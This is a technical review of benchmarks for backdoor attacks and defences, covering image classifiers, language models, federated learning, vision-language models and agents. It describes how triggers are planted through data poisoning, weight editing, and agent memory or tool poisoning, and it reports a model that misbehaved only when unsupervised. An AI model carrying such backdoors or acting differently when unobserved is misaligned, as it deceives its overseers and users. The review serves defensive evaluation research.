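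A defence that stops a sophisticated attack can still fail against a simple one, so tests need to include both. A clustering defence designed to remove poisoned training data left BadNets, a simple attack, with an attack success rate of 93.8% on CIFAR-100.

Averages over several attacks also need an undefended baseline. On CIFAR-100 with ResNet-18, the average ASR before any defence was 48% for WaNet and 97% for BadNets, so an ASR of 40% after a defence would be a drop of only 8 percentage points for WaNet but 57 for BadNets.

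### BackdoorBench's results and its missing combinations

BackdoorBench is the other large source of comparisons. In its 2024 results, Wu and colleagues found that most defences removed BadNets easily, while Blended was hard to remove on all four datasets. Most defences also did much worse on Tiny ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or the GTSRB traffic signs. These results are for one network, PreAct-ResNet18, at a poisoning rate of 5%.

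Tiny ImageNet is still a modest test, with a fifth as many classes as ImageNet-1K and much smaller images. A defence that does worse on Tiny ImageNet than on simpler datasets may also struggle on larger ones, but a good result there doesn't show that it will scale further.

Repaired models also recovered the correct answer for a triggered image less often on datasets with more classes. Recovery was best on CIFAR-10, followed by GTSRB, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. Wu and colleagues suggest that more classes make the correct label harder to recover. This can't be the whole explanation for CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, because even the clean PreAct-ResNet18 had an accuracy of only 71.0% on CIFAR-100 and 57.8% on Tiny ImageNet.

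The published total of 11,492 attack-defence pairs is smaller than the experiment's design implies. Wu and colleagues describe testing 12 attacks against 16 defences at 5 poisoning rates, on 4 datasets and 4 networks:

12 × 16 × 5 × 4 × 4 = 15,360

The reported total is about 75% of this. The 2022 total given by Wu and colleagues counted undefended attacks as an extra condition. Counted that way, the full grid has 16,320 entries and the reported total is 70% of it.

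Between 3,868 and 4,828 combinations are therefore unaccounted for. Some may have been impossible because, for example, ANP, EP and BNP use batch-normalisation layers, which standard vision transformers don't have. Other runs may have failed or taken too long. Leaving out a defence's failures would raise its average and could change its rank.

### The defence effectiveness rate

BackdoorBench combines a defence's effects on ASR and clean accuracy in a single number, the defence effectiveness rate (DER):

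DER = [max(0, fall in ASR) − max(0, fall in clean accuracy) + 1] / 2

Suppose a repair reduces the ASR from 95% to 10% and clean accuracy from 93% to 88%. The falls are 0.85 and 0.05, so the DER is (0.85 − 0.05 + 1) / 2 = 0.90. A defence that changes nothing has a DER of 0.50, so a score just above 0.50 is close to useless. Other cases show what the number can hide:

| Case | ASR | Clean accuracy | DER |
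|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 95% → 95% | 93% → 93% | 0.50 |
| Good repair | 95% → 10% | 93% → 88% | 0.90 |
| Slightly lower ASR, larger loss of accuracy | 95% → 5% | 93% → 83% | 0.90 |
| Ruined model | 95% → 0% | 93% → 10% | 0.56 |
| Perfect repair of a weak backdoor | 20% → 0% | 93% → 93% | 0.60 |

The formula weights a point of ASR and a point of clean accuracy equally. Few users of a traffic-sign classifier would accept a ten-point loss of accuracy to reduce the ASR from 10% to 0%, but the DER would be the same before and after that change. The formula also rates a useless model above an unrepaired one. Because it treats a rise in ASR as no change, it does not penalise a defence that accidentally strengthens the backdoor.

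The highest possible DER is (1 + original ASR) / 2, so even a perfect defence can't score above 0.60 against an attack that succeeds 20% of the time. A low DER for Blended could therefore mean that the attack is hard to remove or that it was weak to begin with. The second explanation is unlikely here, because Blended had an ASR above 99% on three of BackdoorBench's four datasets when Tajalli and colleagues tested it at the same poisoning rate.

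### When more poisoning makes removal easier

More poisoned examples usually strengthen a backdoor, but they can also make it easier to remove. Wu and colleagues compared poisoning rates from 0.1% to 10% on CIFAR-10. Without a defence, ASR mostly rose with the poisoning rate. After ordinary fine-tuning, Fine-Pruning, NAD or Neural Cleanse, ASR tended to rise at first and then fall sharply as the poisoning rate increased.

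All four methods retrain the model on a small set of clean images. Wu and colleagues examined fine-tuning more closely against LC, a clean-label attack. With 5% poisoning, the model already classified 99% of the clean fine-tuning images correctly, so retraining had little to correct and barely changed its neurons. With 10% poisoning, it classified only 92% correctly, so retraining changed the neurons more and also weakened the backdoor.

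The effect was even clearer with ABL, which uses differences in training loss to isolate suspicious examples and then makes the model unlearn them. Against LC with 5% poisoning, all 500 examples it isolated were clean, so the unlearning couldn't affect the backdoor. With 10% poisoning, all 500 were poisoned.

The CIFAR-100 results of Abad and colleagues show a similar pattern for some defences. As poisoning increased from 0.5% to 20%, the average ASR fell from 32.0% to 25.0% after NAD and from 34.3% to 20.7% after PDB. After Metasift, however, it rose from 8.3% to 68.3%. Either kind of defence could therefore rank higher if they were compared at only one poisoning rate, and an attacker can choose the rate at which the defence is weakest.

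### Repeating the training

The random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices, can affect an attack before any defence runs. Wu and colleagues note that the attack success rate (ASR) often varies widely when researchers repeat an attack with a new random selection of poisoned images. The selection mattered more at a poisoning rate of 1% than at 10%.

Abad and colleagues ran each defence ten times against BadNets with 0.5% poisoning, using CIFAR-100 and ResNet-18. Clean accuracy was stable for most defences, but ASR varied considerably for more than half. If two defences have ASRs of 15% and 20% in single runs, and each can vary by 15 points, another run could easily reverse their order. Publishing every run, or at least the average and the spread, would show whether this is likely.

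It also matters which part of the experiment researchers repeat. Song and colleagues ran each repair three times with different sets of clean images, but always on the same backdoored model. This shows how much the repair varies, but not whether it would work on another model with the same kind of backdoor. Testing that would require training the attack again.

The 2,798 successful runs by Abad and colleagues took more than 170 days of computing, or about an hour and a half each, so running every test ten times would take more than 1,700 days. Failed and preparatory runs added to the total, and the whole project used the annual allowance of two accounts on Snellius, the Dutch national supercomputer. Running the whole grid once, then repeating only the combinations in which the leading defences have similar scores, would take less computing time.

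### What ten models can establish

Pang and colleagues tested TrojanZoo's detectors on ten backdoored models per attack. Abad and colleagues also poisoned ten models to test three model inspectors, Neural Cleanse, Unicorn and BAN. Several of the same researchers helped invent BAN. The inspectors generally detected successful BadNets and AdvDoor backdoors but missed successful Narcissus ones. They did slightly better on ResNet-18 than on other networks.

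Ten models can reveal a large failure, but they can't measure a detection rate precisely. Suppose a detector catches all ten. If its true detection rate is p, the chance of this result is p¹⁰. A standard 95% interval includes every value of p for which that chance is at least 2.5%:

p¹⁰ = 0.025, so p = 0.025^(1/10) ≈ 0.69

The true rate could therefore be as low as about 69%. If the detector catches nine of the ten, the interval runs from about 55% to nearly 100%. To show that a detector catches at least 90% of such models, a tester would need about 36 detections without a miss, or 72 to show at least 95%.

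Small samples also make detectors hard to rank. Suppose two detectors examine the same ten backdoored models, and one catches all ten while the other catches seven. If the detectors were equally good, each of the three disagreements would be equally likely to favour either one, so there would be a 1 in 4 chance that all three favoured the same detector. A lead of 100% to 70% is therefore weak evidence that the first detector is better.

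These calculations assume that each model is an independent example of the attack. Ten copies of one model with slightly different repairs would provide much less information than ten independent models. A narrow interval for BadNets on CIFAR-10 also gives no information about Narcissus or ImageNet-1K. With limited computing time, a tester has to choose between measuring one condition precisely and covering more conditions roughly.

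### Losses hidden by average clean accuracy

A repaired model can keep its average accuracy and still become much worse at recognising a particular class. In an example from Song and colleagues, D3 repaired a CIFAR-100 model with an Input-Aware backdoor, an attack that creates a different trigger for each image. The repair did very well on the usual measures, as the ASR fell to 0.05% and average clean accuracy rose by 0.72 points, but in each of three runs at least one class lost between 24 and 26 points of accuracy.

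Average accuracy hides losses in individual classes. With 100 equally common classes, a 50-point loss in one class lowers the average by only half a point. Gains in other classes can also cancel a loss completely, as when accuracy falls by 20 points for one class and rises by 20 points for an equally common one.

Song and colleagues therefore compare each class before and after repair, counting only losses. They report the largest loss and the average loss among the worst-affected fifth of classes, which shows whether the damage extends beyond a single class.

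The choice of measure can change a ranking. On the ResNet18 models with a BadNets backdoor described above, ANP ranked third of the six methods both by average accuracy, with a loss of 1.91 points, and by average loss in the worst-affected fifth of classes, at 12.4 points. It ranked last by the largest loss in any single class, at 52 points. Fine-tuning did best on that measure, at 13.7 points.

That class was the attacker's target class, where damage is plausible because repair tries to make the model less likely to choose it. But in 36 of 48 combinations of dataset, attack and repair method, the target class was never the worst affected, so checking it alone would miss most of the damage. Different repair methods also tended to harm different classes, so a tester can't rely on a fixed list of vulnerable ones.

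Part of a worst-class loss can be due to chance. CIFAR-100 has only 100 test images per class, so each image changes a class's accuracy by one percentage point. Suppose a repair changes whether the model is right on ten images in each class, with gains and losses equally likely. The largest loss among the 100 classes would typically be about 8 points, even though the repair had no tendency to harm any class. ANP's loss of 52 points is far too large to explain this way, but the 9-point loss after fine-tuning a WaNet model could be mostly chance.

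Testers could repair a clean model in the same way to help identify why some classes lose accuracy. If the same classes lose accuracy in the clean model, the repair method itself is probably responsible. If they lose accuracy only in the backdoored model, removing the backdoor is more likely to be the cause. Testers could also test the worst-affected classes on more images to check whether the loss persists.

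## Attack routes and kinds of model the image frameworks leave out

TrojanZoo, BackdoorBench and BackdoorBox all test image classifiers, most of them small. Pang and colleagues acknowledged several gaps when they described TrojanZoo in 2022. It covered only image classification and lacked some recently published attacks and defences. In their experiments, they mainly assumed that the victim reuses a model someone else trained, and they used a few popular networks and one fixed split of each dataset into training and test images.

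TrojanZoo describes plans to add language processing, federated learning and reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward, but none of the three is in the repository. It also describes work on other attack routes as under way. The documentation describes some support for clean-label attacks and for filtering training data, but the paper has no experiments on either.

Another route on their list is knowledge distillation, in which a user trains a new model to imitate an existing one. If the existing model has a backdoor, the new model may acquire it too.

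A fixed division of the data makes scores easier to compare, since every method is tested on the same images. But it can't show how much a score depends on the choice of images. To measure that, a user would have to pool the images, divide them again at random several times and train new models for each division.

### Clean-label attacks and poisoned training sets

In a clean-label attack, an attacker who wants triggered images classified as airplanes can alter only pictures of airplanes. This makes the attack harder, because the network can recognise the airplane without learning the trigger.

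This restriction also limits the poisoning rate. With equal-sized classes, the attacker can alter at most 10% of a ten-class dataset, 1% of CIFAR-100 and 0.1% of a dataset with 1,000 classes. BadNets therefore cannot be compared with a clean-label attack on CIFAR-100 at a poisoning rate of 5%. This may explain why some combinations are missing from BackdoorBench's results.

Wu and colleagues mark five of BackdoorBench's 20 attacks as clean-label: LC, SIG, CTRL, Refool and Marksman. Marksman's classification is doubtful, because elsewhere in the paper they give it as an example of an attack that changes labels. The repository's README lists the other four but not Marksman. TrojanZoo also includes Refool, under the name Reflection Backdoor, but Pang and colleagues did not study it as a clean-label attack.

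BackdoorBench also has defences for someone who holds the training data. Five of them (SCAn, Beatrix, SPECTRE, AGPD and a version of STRIP) search the data for poisoned examples before the final training. Three others (ABL, DBD and D-ST) replace ordinary training with a multi-step procedure that looks for suspicious examples while the model learns. The paper's table lists Activation Clustering and Spectral Signatures as defences for use after training, presumably because they examine the activity of a model already trained on the suspect data.

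A data-cleaning defence can find most of the poisoned examples and still fail. If an attacker poisons 2,500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images and a filter removes 94% of them, the remaining 150 make up about 0.3% of the data. In tests by Tajalli and colleagues, Adap-Patch had an attack success rate (ASR) of 92.2% at that poisoning rate. A test of such a filter should therefore include training a model on the cleaned data and measuring the ASR.

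BackdoorBench does not close the gap in scale, since it offers no counterpart to the ImageNet-1K tests.

### Why image metrics do not carry over to language models

An image classifier chooses from a fixed list of classes, whereas a language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. An attacker may want it to produce a particular sentence, write insecure code or obey harmful requests. In one test model from the TrojAI programme, the trigger made the answers condescending. There is no fixed list of such behaviours, so a detector like Neural Cleanse has no group of normal classes for comparison.

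ASR also becomes harder to measure. A program can check whether a response contains a fixed sentence, but a person or another model has to judge whether it is condescending. The measurement needs a baseline too, since a model may misbehave without any trigger. *BackdoorVLM* (2025), a benchmark for models that take both images and text, includes jailbreaks, in which a model obeys requests it should refuse. One model it tests, LLaVA-1.5-7B, obeyed 35.6% of harmful requests before anyone planted a backdoor. After backdoor training with a small image patch as the trigger, it obeyed 32.3% of requests with the patch and 26.1% without it. The trigger therefore accounts for only about six points of the ASR.

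Clean accuracy has a similar problem. In the same benchmark, the captioning score of another model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, rose from 37.6 to about 138 after backdoor training, probably because the training data included captions from the same collection as the test. This makes the backdoored model look much better than the clean one. A fair baseline would be a model fine-tuned on the same data without the poison.

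For general-purpose language models, TrojAI used MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, in place of clean accuracy. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the programme's final report, give this formula for scoring a repair:

Fidelity = [(ASR before − ASR after) / ASR before] × (MMLU after / MMLU before)

The score is 0 if the repair leaves the ASR unchanged and 1 if it removes the backdoor without loss of knowledge. This avoids a weakness of BackdoorBench's defence effectiveness rate, which gives 0.56 to a repair that reduces ASR from 95% to 0% and accuracy from 93% to 10%. That repair's fidelity is only 0.11 when accuracy replaces MMLU in the calculation.

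But MMLU questions have four options, so a model that has lost all its knowledge still scores about 25%. If it scored 59% before the repair, its fidelity could be as high as 0.42. In the contest, one entry left the models with an average MMLU of 25% and still had a fidelity of 0.30. The best entry shown in the report had a fidelity of 0.52, but its listed ASR after repair was 66%, which would limit its fidelity to about 0.34 if both averages covered the same models. The organisers probably averaged them over different sets.

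### Triggers that are phrases, topics or circumstances

BERT, an early language model, has a vocabulary of 30,522 tokens, which allows about 28 trillion three-token triggers. A program that tried 1,000 a second would need about 900 years to try them all.

The trigger need not be a fixed phrase. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) describes using a writing style or a sentence structure as the trigger. In other experiments that Reese and colleagues review, the trigger was the topic of computer science, or a prompt indicating that the year was 2024. One agent misbehaved only when it inferred that nobody was supervising it. According to *You Are the Trigger* (2026), a trigger can also be several short strings scattered through a conversation, or the act of fine-tuning the model.

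Comparing a recovered trigger with the real one is less informative for language models than for images. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted trigger also produced harmful responses from backdoored models, and that moving the trigger within the prompt made little difference. A detector that recovers the wrong word may therefore still have found one that activates the backdoor.

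Image detectors find triggers by making small changes to pixels, but words can't be changed in small steps. PICCOLO, a detector for text classifiers, instead represents each candidate word as probabilities over the whole vocabulary, such as 60% "blue" and 40% "river". It adjusts the probabilities to cause misclassification, then checks whether the model is unusually sensitive to any of the likely words. DBS, a related method, starts with mixtures of words and gradually forces each mixture towards a single word.

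PICCOLO had a ROC-AUC of about 0.9 in tests on 3,839 models. ROC-AUC is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Unlike a true positive rate, it doesn't depend on a threshold.

### OpenBackdoor and BackdoorLLM

OpenBackdoor, which Cui, Yuan and colleagues presented in *A Unified Evaluation of Textual Backdoor Learning* (2022), is the closest equivalent of TrojanZoo for text classifiers. It distinguishes attackers who release a poisoned dataset, a general pre-trained model or a model already fine-tuned for a task. To check whether poisoned text would look suspicious, it measures grammatical errors, how predictable the wording is and how much of the original meaning survives. Image frameworks do not need the last measure, because a small square on a stop sign does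 not make it a different sign, whereas adding "not" to a film review can reverse its meaning.

BackdoorLLM covers models that generate text and, according to Reese and colleagues, includes four kinds of attack: poisoning the training data, editing the weights, steering the model's internal activity, and corrupting the examples of worked reasoning in a prompt. Its developers tested models from the Llama and Mistral families on instruction following, harmful requests and mathematical reasoning. They found that backdoors worked across these models and that larger models might be more vulnerable to some attacks. Even backdoors with low attack success rates could make jailbreaks much more likely to succeed.

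### TrojAI's language-model rounds

TrojAI began with image classifiers and later added six sets of models for older language tasks, such as judging sentiment, finding names and answering questions from a passage. These contain 6,882 models. The three sets of large language models contain only 194, about 1% of the programme's 19,264 models, but take up a quarter of the storage:

| Set | Task for contestants | Models for training the detector or repair | Models for the test |
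|---|---|---|---|
| llm-pretrain-apr2024 | Detect backdoors | 12 | 12 |
| llm-instruct-oct2024 | Detect backdoors | 11 | 136 |
| mitigation-llm-instruct-oct2024 | Remove backdoors | 2 | 21 |

The organisers made all three sets, including the one with "pretrain" in its name, by fine-tuning existing models, because training from scratch would have cost too much. The sets therefore can't show whether a detector finds backdoors planted during the original training.

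The first triggers for large language models were too easy to find. The organisers wrote words and short phrases by hand and trained the models to answer each with a fixed response. Fine-tuning made the models memorise the triggers as well as the responses. For example, a model trained on the trigger "mercury laboratory thermometer" would complete the phrase whenever a prompt ended in "mercury".

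For a later round, the organisers used a Llama model to write poisoned answers to ordinary questions. In one example, the trigger made the backdoored model answer correctly and then advertise a fictional product related to the question. The trigger was still a fixed phrase, but the response varied, and the model produced advertisements that were not in its training data.

The most successful detector in the earlier round, BAIT, looks for the attacker's response instead of the trigger:

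1. Add one token from the vocabulary to the end of many ordinary prompts.
2. Find the tokens that the model considers most likely to come next, averaged over the prompts.
3. Add a likely token and repeat, building up a sequence.
4. Do the same for every other starting token, and flag the model if any sequence remains very likely throughout.

BAIT works because a model trained to produce a fixed sentence tends to continue that sentence once it has started, even without the trigger, so BAIT has to try tens of thousands of starting tokens instead of trillions of phrases. In its developers' tests on 125 models, it had an average ROC-AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.61 for five search methods they adapted for comparison. In TrojAI's April 2024 round, it scored a perfect 1.00.

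That round had only 12 test models. If six had backdoors and a detector found all six, its true detection rate could still be as low as 54%, by the same calculation as for TrojanZoo's groups of ten. The target texts were also fixed sentences. When the attacker wants an advertisement suited to each question, no single sequence of words recurs, so BAIT has less of a pattern to detect.

The organisers also admitted a backdoored model to this round only if each of its triggers had an ASR above 95%. They later took the best detectors from four teams, all of which had a ROC-AUC of 1.00 in the official test, and ran them on 12 models with weaker backdoors. The results varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. In an earlier question-answering round, weaker backdoors had made much less difference, with a median fall in ROC-AUC of less than 0.05.

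A minimum attack success rate (ASR) keeps failed attacks out of a test, but in this case it also removed the hard cases. An attacker who can reach thousands of users may be satisfied with a trigger that works one time in five. Testers could report results separately for strong and weak backdoors, and exclude only models in which the trigger has no measurable effect.

Despite the perfect scores, Reese and colleagues describe large language models as an unsolved security problem for which traditional detection methods are obsolete. Their warning is mainly about triggers based on abstract concepts or the context of a conversation, whereas the scores come from models of modest size with strong backdoors triggered by fixed phrases. They also list speech, advanced reasoning models and agents as areas that TrojAI did not cover.

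### How backdoors enter large language models

Language models go through several stages of training, and an attacker can interfere with any of them. Reese and colleagues summarise experiments on four routes:

| Route | What the attacker alters | Amount that worked |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Text from the web | 0.1% of the data for three of four goals; 0.001% to make the model stop giving useful answers |
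| Reinforcement learning from human feedback | People's judgements of which response is better | About 5% of the judgements |
| Direct preference optimisation, a simpler way to train on such judgements | The same kind of judgements | 0.5% |
| Editing a finished model | Weights in selected layers | 15 clean examples and their poisoned counterparts |

The pre-training percentages refer to backdoors that survived later safety training. Jailbreaks were the fourth goal and survived less well.

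Measuring poisoned data as a percentage can be misleading for large training sets. In October 2025, Souly and colleagues reported that the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs stays nearly constant as models and their training data grow. About 250 documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor that made models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters write gibberish. That is 0.025% of a collection of a million documents, and 0.00025% of a collection of 100 million. A benchmark that poisons the same percentage at every size would therefore exaggerate how many documents an attacker needs for a large model. Backdoors with more complicated goals may need more documents.

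An attacker may not have to break into anything to plant poisoned training data. Some large datasets are spread over many internet domains, and when a domain's registration lapses, anyone can buy it and replace the files. Reese and colleagues had not seen hidden triggers used in real attacks by January 2026. Researchers ran TrojAI's detectors on models from public repositories and found no coordinated attack on widely used systems.

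### Recovering triggers from large models

Microsoft's *Trigger in the Haystack* scanner, which Bullwinkel and colleagues introduced in 2026, exploits the tendency of language models to memorise training examples. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes its main steps:

1. Make the model generate text in the hope that it will reproduce some of its poisoned training examples.
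2. Look for strings that recur in this text.
3. Rank the strings by how they affect the model's output and its attention, the mechanism that determines how much each token influences the others.

The scanner needs no knowledge of the trigger or the attacker's goal, and it doesn't retrain the model. In tests on six models backdoored to write insecure code, it found a working trigger for most of them.

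The scanner suits fixed triggers better than topics. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a test of its first step on a model whose trigger was an obsessive interest in Harry Potter. Only one of 512 generated texts was related to the trigger, and it was an ordinary question about the title of the fourth book, which would not have activated the backdoor. A detection score from the same study ranked this text second, but the first and third were meaningless strings of numbers and arithmetic, so an investigator would have had to guess which of the three mattered. The test did not include the scanner's later steps, though these could hardly recover a trigger that the generated text does not contain.

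Other researchers try to recognise a backdoor when it becomes active, without first finding the trigger. One tool is a linear probe, a simple classifier applied to a model's internal activity. In TrojAI's April 2024 models, the best probe for each backdoor had an average ROC-AUC of 0.935. The average was 0.998 when the organisers planted the backdoor using training text with the attacker's response immediately after the trigger, and 0.865 when the response came at a random later point.

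These probes were trained on examples that contained the real trigger, which a defender would not have. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites experiments in which probes trained on general examples without the trigger also detected when a model was about to misbehave, with scores above 0.99. However, an attacker who knows about the probe could train the model to avoid it, and the result may not hold for other model families.

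Recognising the trigger's effect inside a model is also not enough to stop it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. It broke down the models' activity into separate features, some of which identified triggered prompts almost perfectly. The features that detected the trigger did not necessarily control the change of language, but removing certain other features could suppress the switch.

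### Federated learning

In federated learning, many devices train copies of a model on their own data and send the model updates to a server, which combines them. The server never sees the data, so it can't search it for poisoned examples. An attacker who controls some of the devices can poison their data or alter the updates they send.

If ten devices take part in a round and their changes are simply averaged, each contributes a tenth of the result. An attacker can compensate by multiplying a device's changes by ten. Once the model has nearly finished training, the honest devices send only small changes, so the average is close to what the attacker wanted.

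*BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) is a framework for this setting with 14 attacks and 17 defences. It covers image classification, sentiment analysis and next-word prediction. Some of its datasets keep each person's handwriting or messages on a separate simulated device, which is more realistic than dividing a dataset artificially. BackFed simulates training on several devices at once, and with 100 devices per round it ran more than seven times as fast as an earlier framework, FLPoison.

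In its standard test, the attacker controls 10% of the devices and poisons 20 of every 64 examples on them. The attack lasts 300 rounds, and honest training then continues for another 300 to show how long the backdoor survives. Image frameworks that test a finished model do not measure this.

Dao and colleagues also found errors in earlier researchers' code. One program used the same data to train a backdoor and to test it. Another implemented the DeepSight defence incorrectly, which made the defence much worse at spotting malicious changes. Most attacks added the trigger after the pixel values were rescaled, instead of adding it to the original image.

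One of Dao and colleagues' corrections may be wrong. The A3FL attack limits pixel values to between −2 and 2, which they call impossible because rescaled values must lie between 0 and 1. That is true if the program only divides the original values by 255. If it also subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, as many programs do, values near −2 or 2 are normal. The attack became much weaker after the correction, so it matters which rescaling the program used.

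BackFed's experiments use models with fewer than 20 million parameters because phones and similar devices have limited computing power. The results may not apply to groups of companies or hospitals that train a large language model together.

### Models that combine images and text

BackdoorVLM tests 12 attacks on two models with about 7 billion parameters each. The trigger can be in the text, the image or both. The attacker may want the model to refuse a request, add a message to its answer, obey a harmful request, mistake one object for another, or describe a different image.

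With about 1% of the training data poisoned, text triggers had an ASR above 90% for every goal except mistaking one object for another, where the figures ranged from 18% to 78%. The familiar image attacks were less reliable. These are the ASRs when the goal was to make the model refuse:

| Trigger | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets, as text | 100.0% | 99.9% |
| BadNets, as an image patch | 0.0% | 5.2% |
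| Blended, as a faint second image | 97.3% | 64.3% |

The BadNets patch, the standard easy case for image classifiers, almost always failed here. When both the text and the image contained a trigger, the text trigger usually had most of the effect. A detector that searches only for image triggers could therefore miss the stronger trigger.

### Agents

An agent is a system in which a language model plans a task, looks up stored information and uses tools such as a web browser. *BackdoorAgent* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) puts seven attacks on agents into one framework. The attacks target an agent's planning, memory or tools, and the tasks are answering questions, writing code, using websites and driving.

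Some of these attacks leave the model's weights unchanged. BadChain adds a corrupted example of reasoning to the prompt, while PoisonedRAG and AgentPoison place malicious text in the sources the agent searches. A user could inspect the model thoroughly and find nothing wrong. The framework therefore records the agent's plans, retrieved text and tool results at every step. With a GPT model, the trigger persisted into later steps in 44% of planning attacks, 78% of memory attacks and 60% of tool attacks.

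The same model can resist an attack on one task and give way to it on another, as these ASRs show:

| Model and task | BadChain | PoisonedRAG | AgentPoison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, code | 1.0% | 80.1% | 86.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, websites | 97.4% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini, code | 61.1% | 92.3% | 98.0% |
| GPT-4o mini, websites | 0% | 4.5% | 8.9% |

A single security score for each model would hide these differences. The strongest models available in late 2026 are newer than these and might give different results.

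Accuracy also means something different for agents. An image classifier can't assign a triggered stop sign to both the correct class and the attacker's class, but an agent's run can count as both a completed task and a successful attack. In the website test of BadChain, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an ASR of 97.4% and a task success rate of 98.4% on the same runs, so at least 95.8% of them counted as both. Feng and colleagues give buying the wrong item as an example of an attack on this task. If that happened here, the program that checked for success must have failed to detect it. A test of agents needs to check for harmful side effects as well as task completion.

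### Coverage by attack route

The table also includes BackdoorMBTI, for audio, and TrojAI's four sets of reinforcement-learning models. The organisers planted backdoors in those models by changing the rewards during training.

| Attack route | Data | Kind of model | Available framework | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reused model | Images | Small classifiers | TrojanZoo, BackdoorBench, BackdoorBox | Recent model inspectors, large datasets |
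| Poisoned training data, including clean-label attacks | Images | Small classifiers | BackdoorBench | Datasets with 1,000 or more classes |
| Poisoned data or reused model | Text | Classifiers | OpenBackdoor, TrojAI's older language sets | Models that generate text |
| Poisoned data | Audio | Classifiers | BackdoorMBTI | Speech in large general-purpose models |
| Poisoned fine-tuning, edited weights or corrupted prompts | Text | Large language models | BackdoorLLM, TrojAI's three newer sets | Triggers based on topic or context, weak backdoors |
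| Poisoned web text in pre-training | Text | Large language models | None of those described here | Affordable models with backdoors from pre-training |
| Malicious participants in federated learning | Images and text | Models below 20 million parameters | BackFed | Large language models |
| Poisoned fine-tuning | Images with text | Vision-language models | BackdoorVLM | Comparisons of defences, larger models |
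| Corrupted plans, memory or tools | Text, websites, driving | Agents | BackdoorAgent | Comparisons of defences, checks for side effects |
| Altered rewards | Simulated environments | Reinforcement-learning agents | TrojAI's reinforcement-learning sets | An open library of attacks and defences |
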